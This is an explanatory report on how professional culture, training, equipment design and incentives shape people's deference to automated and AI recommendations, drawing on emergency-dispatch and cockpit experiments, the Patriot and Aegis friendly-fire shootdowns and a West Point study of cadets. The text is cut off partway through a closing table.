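# How professional cultures shape deference to AI recommendations in high-stakes work

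## What deference is and how it is measured

Deference to AI recommendations means acting on a machine's advice without independent reasons to think it is right in that case. It can arise wherever software proposes a diagnosis, a risk score or a target and a person formally decides, as now happens in medicine, aviation, insurance, the courts and the armed forces. Engineers call such software a decision-support system, and its recommendations may come from a neural network or a decades-old rule-based alarm. Whether people challenge these recommendations depends partly on the software, the time available and their own skill. It may also depend on professional culture, meaning the shared habits, values and rules that people learn when they train for an occupation and that rank, reputation and career rewards enforce.

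*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial in Copenhagen that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. A machine-learning model analyzed emergency calls while dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, answered them. When the conversation suggested a cardiac arrest, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle. The trial hid the alerts on about half of the flagged calls. Dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 confirmed arrests when alerts were shown and 304 of 336 when they were hidden, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model had flagged all 318, so in 22 cases a dispatcher had a correct alert on the screen and still missed the arrest.

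About 82 percent of the alerts assigned to dispatchers' screens were false alarms, concerning people who were not in cardiac arrest. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that following every alert would still have caught 54 more arrests over the trial and raised ambulance dispatches by only 2.7 percent. That is probably worthwhile for the service as a whole, but it is at least understandable that a dispatcher who has seen four in five alerts turn out to be false would discount the next one.

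### Two kinds of mistake

An override is a decision that departs from a recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that people override. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It produces commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice when the evidence supports following it.

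A hypothetical example shows why both failings matter. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer overrides 40 of the 1,000, 25 rightly and 15 wrongly. This removes 25 errors and adds 15, leaving 40. A colleague who always agrees leaves all 50 errors. Another colleague overrides 40 recommendations at random. Since only 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong, about 2 of these overrides will be right and 38 wrong, leaving about 86 errors.

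| Reviewer | Override rate | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Judges each case | 4% | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Overrides at random | 4% | 2 | 38 | 86 |

The number of errors after review equals the system's errors, minus correct overrides, plus incorrect ones. If all errors are equally serious, review therefore helps only when correct overrides outnumber incorrect ones. But errors often differ in seriousness. Missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than sending an ambulance needlessly, and a service might accept several needless ambulances to avoid one missed arrest.

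The two reviewers with the same override rate end up 46 errors apart, so the rate is a poor measure on its own. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and asks auditors to read individual cases as well. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because if the system were wrong once in 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer would override it only once. For tests of people who work with AI, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that examiners must score how well people catch errors together with how well they leave correct output alone.

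Agreement is harder still to interpret. A dispatcher who has already recognized a cardiac arrest from the caller's description when the alert appears agrees with the machine without deferring to it. Experimenters address this by asking for a judgment before and after showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only where a person starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches. When the first judgment matches the advice, the outcome doesn't show whether the person relied on it. A hospital or court that records only final decisions cannot measure over-reliance this way.

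Asking people how much they trust a system does not fill the gap, because a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice. Twenty used novices, and only two used people with expertise in the domain or in AI. Laboratory experiments therefore provide much more evidence about how people in general treat advice than about how years in a profession affect them.

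Oversight is nominal when a human formally reviews decisions but almost never changes the outcome, whether or not the machine is right. The reviewer in the table who always agrees is the extreme case. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues in its analysis of European AI law that being required to click "approve" on every decision does not make a person an overseer if they exercise no judgment. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists what such a person may lack: time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. Some of these depend on design and staffing, and others on how an occupation treats its members.

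### The cockpit experiments of the 1990s

The distinction between omission and commission errors comes from aviation psychology, chiefly from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka's work with NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a simple flight simulator. The students kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed buttons as they passed points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could err but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

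Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that it should have announced, and gave six directives that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. The aid itself was right on 88 events, so its users did almost exactly as well as the aid alone. According to Skitka's figures, the students responded correctly to between five and six of the twelve events the aid got wrong, and missed or mishandled about five of the 88 it got right. They reviewed the aid's output substantially, but their review added less than one correct response per hundred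 events.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 percent when the true figure for its alerts and directives was 94 percent, so blind faith does not explain their errors. Students who estimated more faults in the aid did make fewer errors. Errors were more common among students who felt the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges.

Professional pilots did no better when a false message announced an engine fire. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots used to modern electronic cockpits through simulated flights in which they could commit both kinds of error. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then stated in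 a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Some pilots defended the decision by recalling confirming indicators that had never appeared. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and suggests that experience can make pilots more prone to it, because experienced people tend to see the consistent picture they expect. This is a problem for measuring deference by interview, because these pilots sincerely believed that they had checked.

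Later work has found the same pattern in medicine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly, but wrong advice lowered accuracy well below what participants achieved without advice.

### How a profession could act on the individual

A profession can shape these decisions through training, hierarchy and incentives.

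Training covers what people practise and what examiners grade. Instructors have always told novice pilots to trust their instruments, which is sound advice in cloud, where a pilot's sense of balance is misleading. Aviation Today reports that pilots now also learn to trust the computer. A second experiment by Skitka's group tested whether instruction could reduce deference to an automated aid. It divided 144 students into three groups. The first was told that they could verify the aid's directives, the second that they must, and the third that they must, with an explanation of omission and commission errors. Of six wrong directives, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 respectively. Only the explanation made a statistically reliable difference, and it did not reduce omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the display had no effect.

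An authority gradient is a difference in rank that makes it harder for a junior to contradict a senior. Software can steepen it, because once a senior colleague has accepted a recommendation, a junior who questions the software is also questioning the senior. Skitka has suggested that people also treat the computer itself as an authority. In her study of 144 students, those who worked in pairs made no fewer errors than those who worked alone, so adding a second person is not enough to reduce errors. The result has little bearing on rank, though, because the pilot and co-pilot roles were assigned at random and neither student could damage the other's career.

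Incentives include pay, discipline, lawsuits and reputation. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, observes that no oversight mechanism can guarantee an institution's "willingness to bear the cost of an override". The consequences often fall on the reviewer. In a workplace that treats the recommendation as the standard, a person who wrongly follows it can cite the protocol in their defence, but a person who wrongly overrides it cannot. In other workplaces, professionals are blamed for letting a machine displace clinical or legal judgment. People may also hold themselves accountable. In the Mosier studies, pilots who felt more accountable for their use of the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

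### What else could explain it

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) sort the causes of automation bias into the user, the technical design and the organization. Their organizational case compares the US Army's Patriot missile units, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, with the Navy's Aegis ships. They leave time limits, workload and stress out of the comparison, although they note that these can strengthen or weaken the bias. Anyone who attributes the bias to culture has to account for these factors too.

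Equipment design is a serious alternative to professional culture as an explanation for differences in deference. Aviation Today reports another cockpit study in which 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically. Both groups belonged to the same profession, so the equipment is the more likely cause of the gap.

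The evidence on time pressure is less uniform. Mosier and her colleagues found that pilots under pressure to diagnose a fault quickly searched less thoroughly and were less accurate, especially when their indicators conflicted. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of medication errors, found both error types but no effect from interruptions or more complex tasks. The two results are compatible because interruptions differ from deadlines. Together they suggest that a busy workplace is not enough to explain deference.

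Expertise reduces deference to wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms beside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were staged, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the drop may not be the same size in a working clinic.

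These explanations overlap with the cultural ones. Skill depends partly on training, managers choose the software, and a shortage of time may reflect what an employer rewards. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" for a related reason. They argue that it implies a single fault in the person when several mechanisms may be at work, and that it leads managers to retrain staff even when retraining does not address the cause. The most telling comparison is between workplaces with the same system and similar staff, because the system's design cannot fully explain why they treat its recommendations differently. Culture also cannot fully explain a change in behavior when only the screen has changed.

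### Can an organization learn to catch the machine's errors?

Organizational researchers have argued over a broader version of this problem for decades. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that some technologies produce "normal accidents" because they are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that a small fault spreads before anyone can stop it. Such systems need central control because they are tightly coupled, but their complexity also requires decisions by the people on the spot who understand the equipment. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, explains that on this theory no organization can fully meet both demands, so some accidents are unavoidable.

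Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe are the best-known proponents of the opposing idea, the high-reliability organization. Researchers in this tradition studied groups that run hazardous technology with few accidents, such as the crews of US Navy nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. They credit this record to habits such as close attention to small failures and "deference to expertise", which here means letting the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank. Senior staff make the decisions in routine conditions, and front-line staff take over when something goes wrong.

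The two schools disagree about how much culture can achieve. If Weick and Sutcliffe are right, an organization can train its people to doubt recommendations, protect those who speak up, and expect them to catch many of the machine's errors. Perrow's theory gives less reason for hope, because the reviewer is one more part of a complex system, often with little time and a partial view, and some failures will look normal until it is too late.

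*Machine Failing* faults both schools for beginning their analysis only once the equipment is in service. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps that traced 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage, long before any operator uses the system. When the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy at first blamed the crew. Later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software, and the Navy conceded in its review that designers tend to add automation without considering its effect on operators who trained on older equipment.

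## Patriot and Aegis: two services with similar missile systems and opposite habits

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, and Aegis does a similar job aboard Navy warships. Each combines radar with software that identifies objects, ranks them as threats and can launch an interceptor without a human command. Kahn and colleagues compare the two because the systems are very similar but the services set very different rules for using them. Army crews learned to trust the system more than Navy crews, who learned to check it. Both services have still shot down aircraft by mistake.

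### From radar track to launch

An engagement starts when the radar detects an object and the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and height. Operators or the software then assign the track an identity, such as friend, unknown or hostile, based on the object's position, speed, emitted signals and response to an electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft with a working transponder answers with a code. Enemy missiles and friendly aircraft with broken transponders don't answer.

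Once a track counts as hostile, both systems offer a semi-automatic and an automatic way to fire.

| Step | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the object | Operators do it, or the software does it in an automatic mode | Operators do it, or the software does it under rules that they can switch on separately |
| Firing semi-automatically | The software ranks threats, and an operator must order the launch | The software flags threats, and an operator must order the launch |
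| Firing automatically | The software launches at anything that meets set criteria unless an operator stops it | The same |

An operator who does nothing therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode and permits one in automatic mode. In either mode, a Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight.

The two designs differ in how much control they give operators over the automation. An Aegis crew can, for example, have the software send IFF challenges only within a certain area and do the rest of the identification by hand. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none", with few points at which operators can influence the software's decisions. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

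Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in much lower and busier airspace, where software is far more likely to misidentify an object. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

### What each service taught its crews

The Army changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for crews to handle each step by hand, so Patriot units engaged them in automatic mode. According to Hawley, the apparent success left the Army complacent, despite stories of near misses with friendly aircraft. There had also been a very public failure, in which a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because long continuous running had thrown off the Patriot computer's timing. *Machine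 Failing* reports that specialists already had a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted anyone would run the computer that long without restarting it.

In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper that applied existing research on automation to air defense. He urged the people who developed Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, without success. By 2002, as Kahn and colleagues note, the Army's manual made automatic engagement the default. The manual's reasoning was that a ballistic missile leaves an operator very little time to decide, which is true, but friendly aircraft also fly over a battlefield.

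*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) estimated that a new US Army officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's engagements in about eight months, and an enlisted assistant in about nine. More than half of the enlisted course covered maintenance. In Israel, which also used Patriot, an officer needed at least 31 months and came off alert duty after failing any of the periodic exams. American air traffic controllers took 28 to 40 months. The Israeli example shows that an army can train people far longer on the same system, but the paper gives no error rates for Israeli crews, so the comparison doesn't show how many mistakes the extra training prevents.

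The Army's board of inquiry later also criticized the content of the training. It found that crews practiced "rote drills" instead of exercising judgment, and it considered Patriot too lethal for people "trained to such a limited standard". In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a paper named for the Army's program for fitting equipment to its users, Hawley (2007) adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it saw, but training never covered this. He describes the culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

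The Navy spread the work over more people. Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify an Aegis track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 1991 Navy training manual, which warns that the IFF equipment may well be malfunctioning. It tells crews who get no reply to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact.

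Under the same passage, the crew must assume that the contact is an enemy if time is short, so doubting the equipment does not necessarily make a crew slower to shoot. The Navy issued the manual three years after an Aegis cruiser shot down an airliner. Hawley and colleagues describe more than ten years of Navy research after that disaster, which concluded that Aegis operators needed training in adapting to ambiguous situations and in working as a team. Some of what looks like a long-standing difference between the services in 2003 may therefore be the result of what the Navy learned from the disaster.

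### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. They fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

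The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a British board of inquiry, which blamed many failures. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, though Iraq's known weapons would have justified much narrower criteria. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

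The crew did look for confirmation, so they were not deferring blindly, but the one check available to them gave a misleading result. The board also blamed the way the Army had prepared them, saying in almost the same words as Hawley that they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practiced recognizing generic threats but not spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

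Waiting is a lot to ask of people who think a missile is about to hit them, and whether the crew could have waited also depends on how long they had. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. The crew might have been able to radio the neighboring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds. The Ministry's figure is probably better, because the British board had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder.

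### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a second look before Patriot fired at anything. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby so they could not fire. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed about ten days later.

The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Electromagnetic interference had produced the false track, and *Machine Failing* attributes the interference to Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft. The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only standby had kept the launchers from firing. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

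The interceptor was a type that turns on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of the missile the computer had predicted, and the interceptor hit the plane and killed its pilot. Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had hit.

According to this account, nobody considered a recommendation to fire and accepted it. The Army had added a human check, but the person operating it did not know or had forgotten what lifting it would do. Hawley does not mention anyone at the batteries asking whether the director really meant to shoot, but the order came from a higher headquarters, and a junior crew may not have felt free to ask.

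Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a different account, from a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". That would be a textbook commission error. The disagreement affects how to prevent a repeat. An operator who approves too readily needs practice in questioning the system's recommendations, but a director who misunderstands the mode needs to know the system better, and would also benefit from a display that makes the consequence of the order obvious.

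An Army board of inquiry recommended an official reprimand for the tactical director, judging that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias. In his view, the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged. The board may have been right that the director missed a last chance to save the pilot, but reprimanding one officer does little to change the training that taught everyone else to do the same.

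Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements by US units during the invasion, of which nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, because it includes an incident in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to the plane.

The scarcity of real targets explains much of why two of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were wrong. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic-missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the war, according to Brookings. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. With so few real missiles to shoot at, even an error that rare made almost one engagement in five a mistake. The software's true error rate must have been higher, since many of those flights never came near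 a Patriot battery and pilots complained that the radars regularly locked on to them. Crews who had drilled mainly on real threats had little reason to expect so many of their targets to be false.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence reports had suggested an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had struck another American warship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. Radar operators on the *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Aegis correctly showed it climbing, as an airliner would after takeoff, but crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the plane appeared on the radar.

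Kahn and colleagues present this as harm from a bias against automation. On that reading, people rejected a machine that was right, the reverse of the Patriot shootdowns. The official investigations pointed to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously ignore or misread evidence that does not fit.

But to override a machine, a person must know what it is reporting, and the crew of the *Vincennes* may not have known. *Machine Failing* explains that the Aegis display showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. During the battle, operators had to compare successive readings in their heads, on scratch pads or with a calculator. They may also have mistaken the decreasing distance to the plane for a decreasing altitude.

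The crew may instead have trusted Aegis completely and been misled by accurate figures for the wrong plane. Kristen Ann Dotterway, a Navy officer who reconstructed the events, found evidence that Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131. The computer then matched 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Crew members who asked about 4474 would have received figures for that aircraft, which really was descending.

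A *Newsweek* investigation reported that the tactical officer who directed the *Vincennes*'s weapons was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. This fits a service that relied on people more than on displays, but it is a single anecdote, and it describes an officer who made little use of the machine's information rather than one who examined it critically. The *Vincennes* is therefore weak evidence that the Navy taught its crews to distrust Aegis, and even weaker evidence that distrust led the crew to shoot down the airliner.

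### The case for blaming the software

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* argues that the important mistakes in all these shootdowns came years earlier. The Pentagon has usually bought software through a waterfall process, in which officials and contractors fix the requirements at the start, and the contractor then designs, builds, tests and delivers the product in sequence. Operators get to try it only near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

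Ding expects this to cause three kinds of problems. Displays are hard to read because few operators helped design them. Developers fail to foresee how people will use the system in the field, as with the computer left running at Dhahran. Faults that operators find often remain because it is too late to fix them.

The *Vincennes* case fits well. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. He pressed for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. His managers had some reasonable objections, including limited display space and the danger of overloading operators with information. They also said that the Navy had never asked for the indicator. According to Jaffe, the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting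 of a few hours, and the officers who advised RCA had never operated such systems.

Testing did not make up for this. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported three weeks after the shootdown that Aegis crews could often predict the timing and general direction of a simulated attack. Its staff had done their interviews before the *Vincennes* fired, so hindsight cannot have shaped the criticism much.

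The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment performed poorly and that training exercises had already revealed the problem. It said it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because the money had already been spent.

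Ding concludes that more experienced Patriot crews could not have reduced the risk much, because they had too little time and information to overrule the software. This seems too strong. The British board thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and a tactical director who understood the batteries' mode would not have ordered the launchers to ready with a friendly aircraft in the way. Ding's argument works better for the *Vincennes*, where even a careful operator had to do arithmetic under fire to learn something the screen could have shown.

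The acquisition theory also doesn't explain the main difference between the services, which is that the Army made automatic fire the default while the Navy put several sailors on each track. Both services bought their systems through a waterfall process, which may help explain why both had disasters. Culture may explain the difference in habits, but it doesn't explain why a descending Tornado matched the Patriot software's description of a missile.

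The two explanations are harder to separate than this suggests, because the people who buy and test weapons have habits of their own. The Army's board of inquiry criticized both developers and users for a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". Hawley describes how evaluators, including those in his own field, dismissed operators' errors in tests as training problems for someone to fix later, which mostly didn't happen. This is professional culture too, but it belongs to program managers, testers and contractors, so retraining missile crews would not change it.

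### How much two services can show

The comparison shows that an organization can choose how much to defer to an automated system. Patriot and Aegis had similar modes, and the Army reversed its policy on automatic fire without replacing Patriot. Better software and faster missiles gave it a reason to change the policy, but the Army chose to apply the same setting where many friendly aircraft were flying.

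This comparison doesn't establish that the Navy's habits led to fewer mistakes. A fair test would require data on how often each service's crews accepted wrong recommendations and rejected right ones, over many engagements of similar difficulty. The available record consists of a few disasters, 15 years apart. The services also differed in equipment and staffing, which would affect deference even if their cultures were the same. Two people in a van ran a Patriot battery's engagements, while a cruiser has room for a whole combat information center, and the Aegis crew could automate one step at a time.

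The evidence about the Army also relies heavily on Hawley, who wrote or co-wrote most of the detailed public accounts of Patriot's human problems. Kahn and colleagues draw on him, as does Ding. He was a well-placed witness, but one whose warnings the Army had ignored. The British board, the Army's board and the Defense Science Board also criticized Patriot's training or operating philosophy, which makes his central claim more believable.

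A recent case makes the Navy's approach look less protective. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea within about a minute. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the first missile hit its target, the second missed, and the ship targeted a third jet without firing. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ship's carrier group, and the crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile.

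The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit and survived, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The Navy later found the same IFF software problem on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Its investigators still held the captain responsible because the information available to him, taken as a whole, did not justify firing. The ship had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

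As with the Tornado, a friendly aircraft was returning to base, IFF had failed, and the people deciding had a poor picture of the sky around them. But the *Gettysburg* had far more people in the room, and the Navy had been warning crews about unreliable IFF for more than 30 years. According to Janes, the Navy partly blamed a lack of "forceful backup", its term for crew members stepping in when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. A large crew provides a check only if its members know which equipment has failed and are willing to contradict the captain.

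### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot batteries, first reacted in 2003 by barring crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. The crews launched no more missiles in that campaign. They also faced no more ballistic missiles, which was fortunate because getting permission would often have taken longer than the time available to intercept one. Hawley stresses that distrust has risks too, because a crew that insists on checking everything during a mass missile attack could let some missiles through.

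Over the following years the Army increased oversight of its engagement decisions. Instructors began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), he also describes a new setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before Patriot fires. It served the purpose for which commanders had used standby, without the hidden danger that killed the F/A-18's pilot.

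The Army also modeled a new coordination center for Patriot battalions on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, on the view that two people in a van were no longer enough. When it tested the center with improved software in 2006, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The test crews had completed their scheduled training but had not reached the required standard. This is some evidence that the Navy's arrangement does not work on its own, but because so many things changed at once, the test could not show how well it would have worked with skilled crews.

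Training was the hardest thing to reform. Hawley's team demonstrated a course built on closely supervised practice with expert feedback, and by 2011 units could get extra training equipment to supplement what was built into Patriot. But the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important than the equipment. The Pentagon's director of operational testing, J. Michael Gilmore, later concluded that Patriot needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

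Hawley wrote that by 2017 courses were still not much longer, and most changes were additions to an old curriculum. The Army's personnel system still moved people on before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. American policy had for years required "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined it, and in his experience it often meant little more than having a "warm body" at the controls. He argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

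Hawley sets three requirements for using such systems prudently. Users must accept that the machine is fallible and build trust in it through experience, learning which situations call for closer checking. They also need expertise, which comes from long, hands-on work with difficult cases. Finally, developers must revise the design in light of experience with the product, instead of fixing the requirements at the start. This third requirement is essentially Ding's remedy, and Hawley, who knew Patriot's crews well, recommends it together with the other two.

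Brookings reports that by about 2020 the Army's manual allowed Patriot crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Crews could still choose automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and according to the manual they typically did. This rule protects a friendly plane only if the software recognizes it as a plane. In 2003 the software misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the launch that killed the F/A-18's pilot began with a false report of a ballistic missile.

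## Military officers and AI advice: experiments, Gaza and Iran

The history of Patriot and Aegis does not show how often crews followed wrong recommendations or rejected right ones. Experimenters can count both because they know which recommendations are wrong. In experiments so far, cadets and soldiers have deferred to AI less than critics of military AI had feared. But reports from Gaza and Iran suggest that targets reached human reviewers so fast, or with such poor supporting information, that the reviewers' attitudes to AI may have made little difference.

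### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. Lauren Kahn also co-wrote the comparison of Patriot and Aegis. The cadets, who were all taking a compulsory international relations course, took part in May 2025. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered a small amount of course credit for completing the survey. The public group came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which the researchers narrowed to people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

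Participants had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They judged by three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They began with five practice rounds, in which they had no time limit and were told whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, part of the plane was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds per round. In the five easier rounds, a careful person could work out the answer from what was visible. In the harder ones, one feature was often missing.

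After each answer, participants usually received advice from a supposed team member and could keep or change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and gave either right or wrong advice, which made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. Conditions were assigned at random, so a well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right than one still being tested.

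On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this mistake. Kahn and colleagues therefore also looked only at trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and participants' background in AI and beliefs about it. The estimated chance of following the wrong advice was 8.3 percent for cadets (with a margin of error of about four percentage points) and 18.2 percent for the public (about three points). By either measure, cadets made this commission error less than half as often as the public.

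Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it had not. The public's rates were nearly the same in both cases, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. For cadets, it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in ordinary life it is sensible to rely more on a tested system. In the experiment, though, the label was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, so cadets who responded to it were taking someone's word that the adviser was good. An army that vouches for a system before there is evidence that it works well could expect the same response.

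### Did cadets reject good advice?

The study also reports "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, in 44.4 percent of cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's. The trial counts do not support the study's conclusion from these figures that both groups were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
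| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of wrong-advice trials, if half the advice was wrong | about 8% | about 18% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 | 718 |
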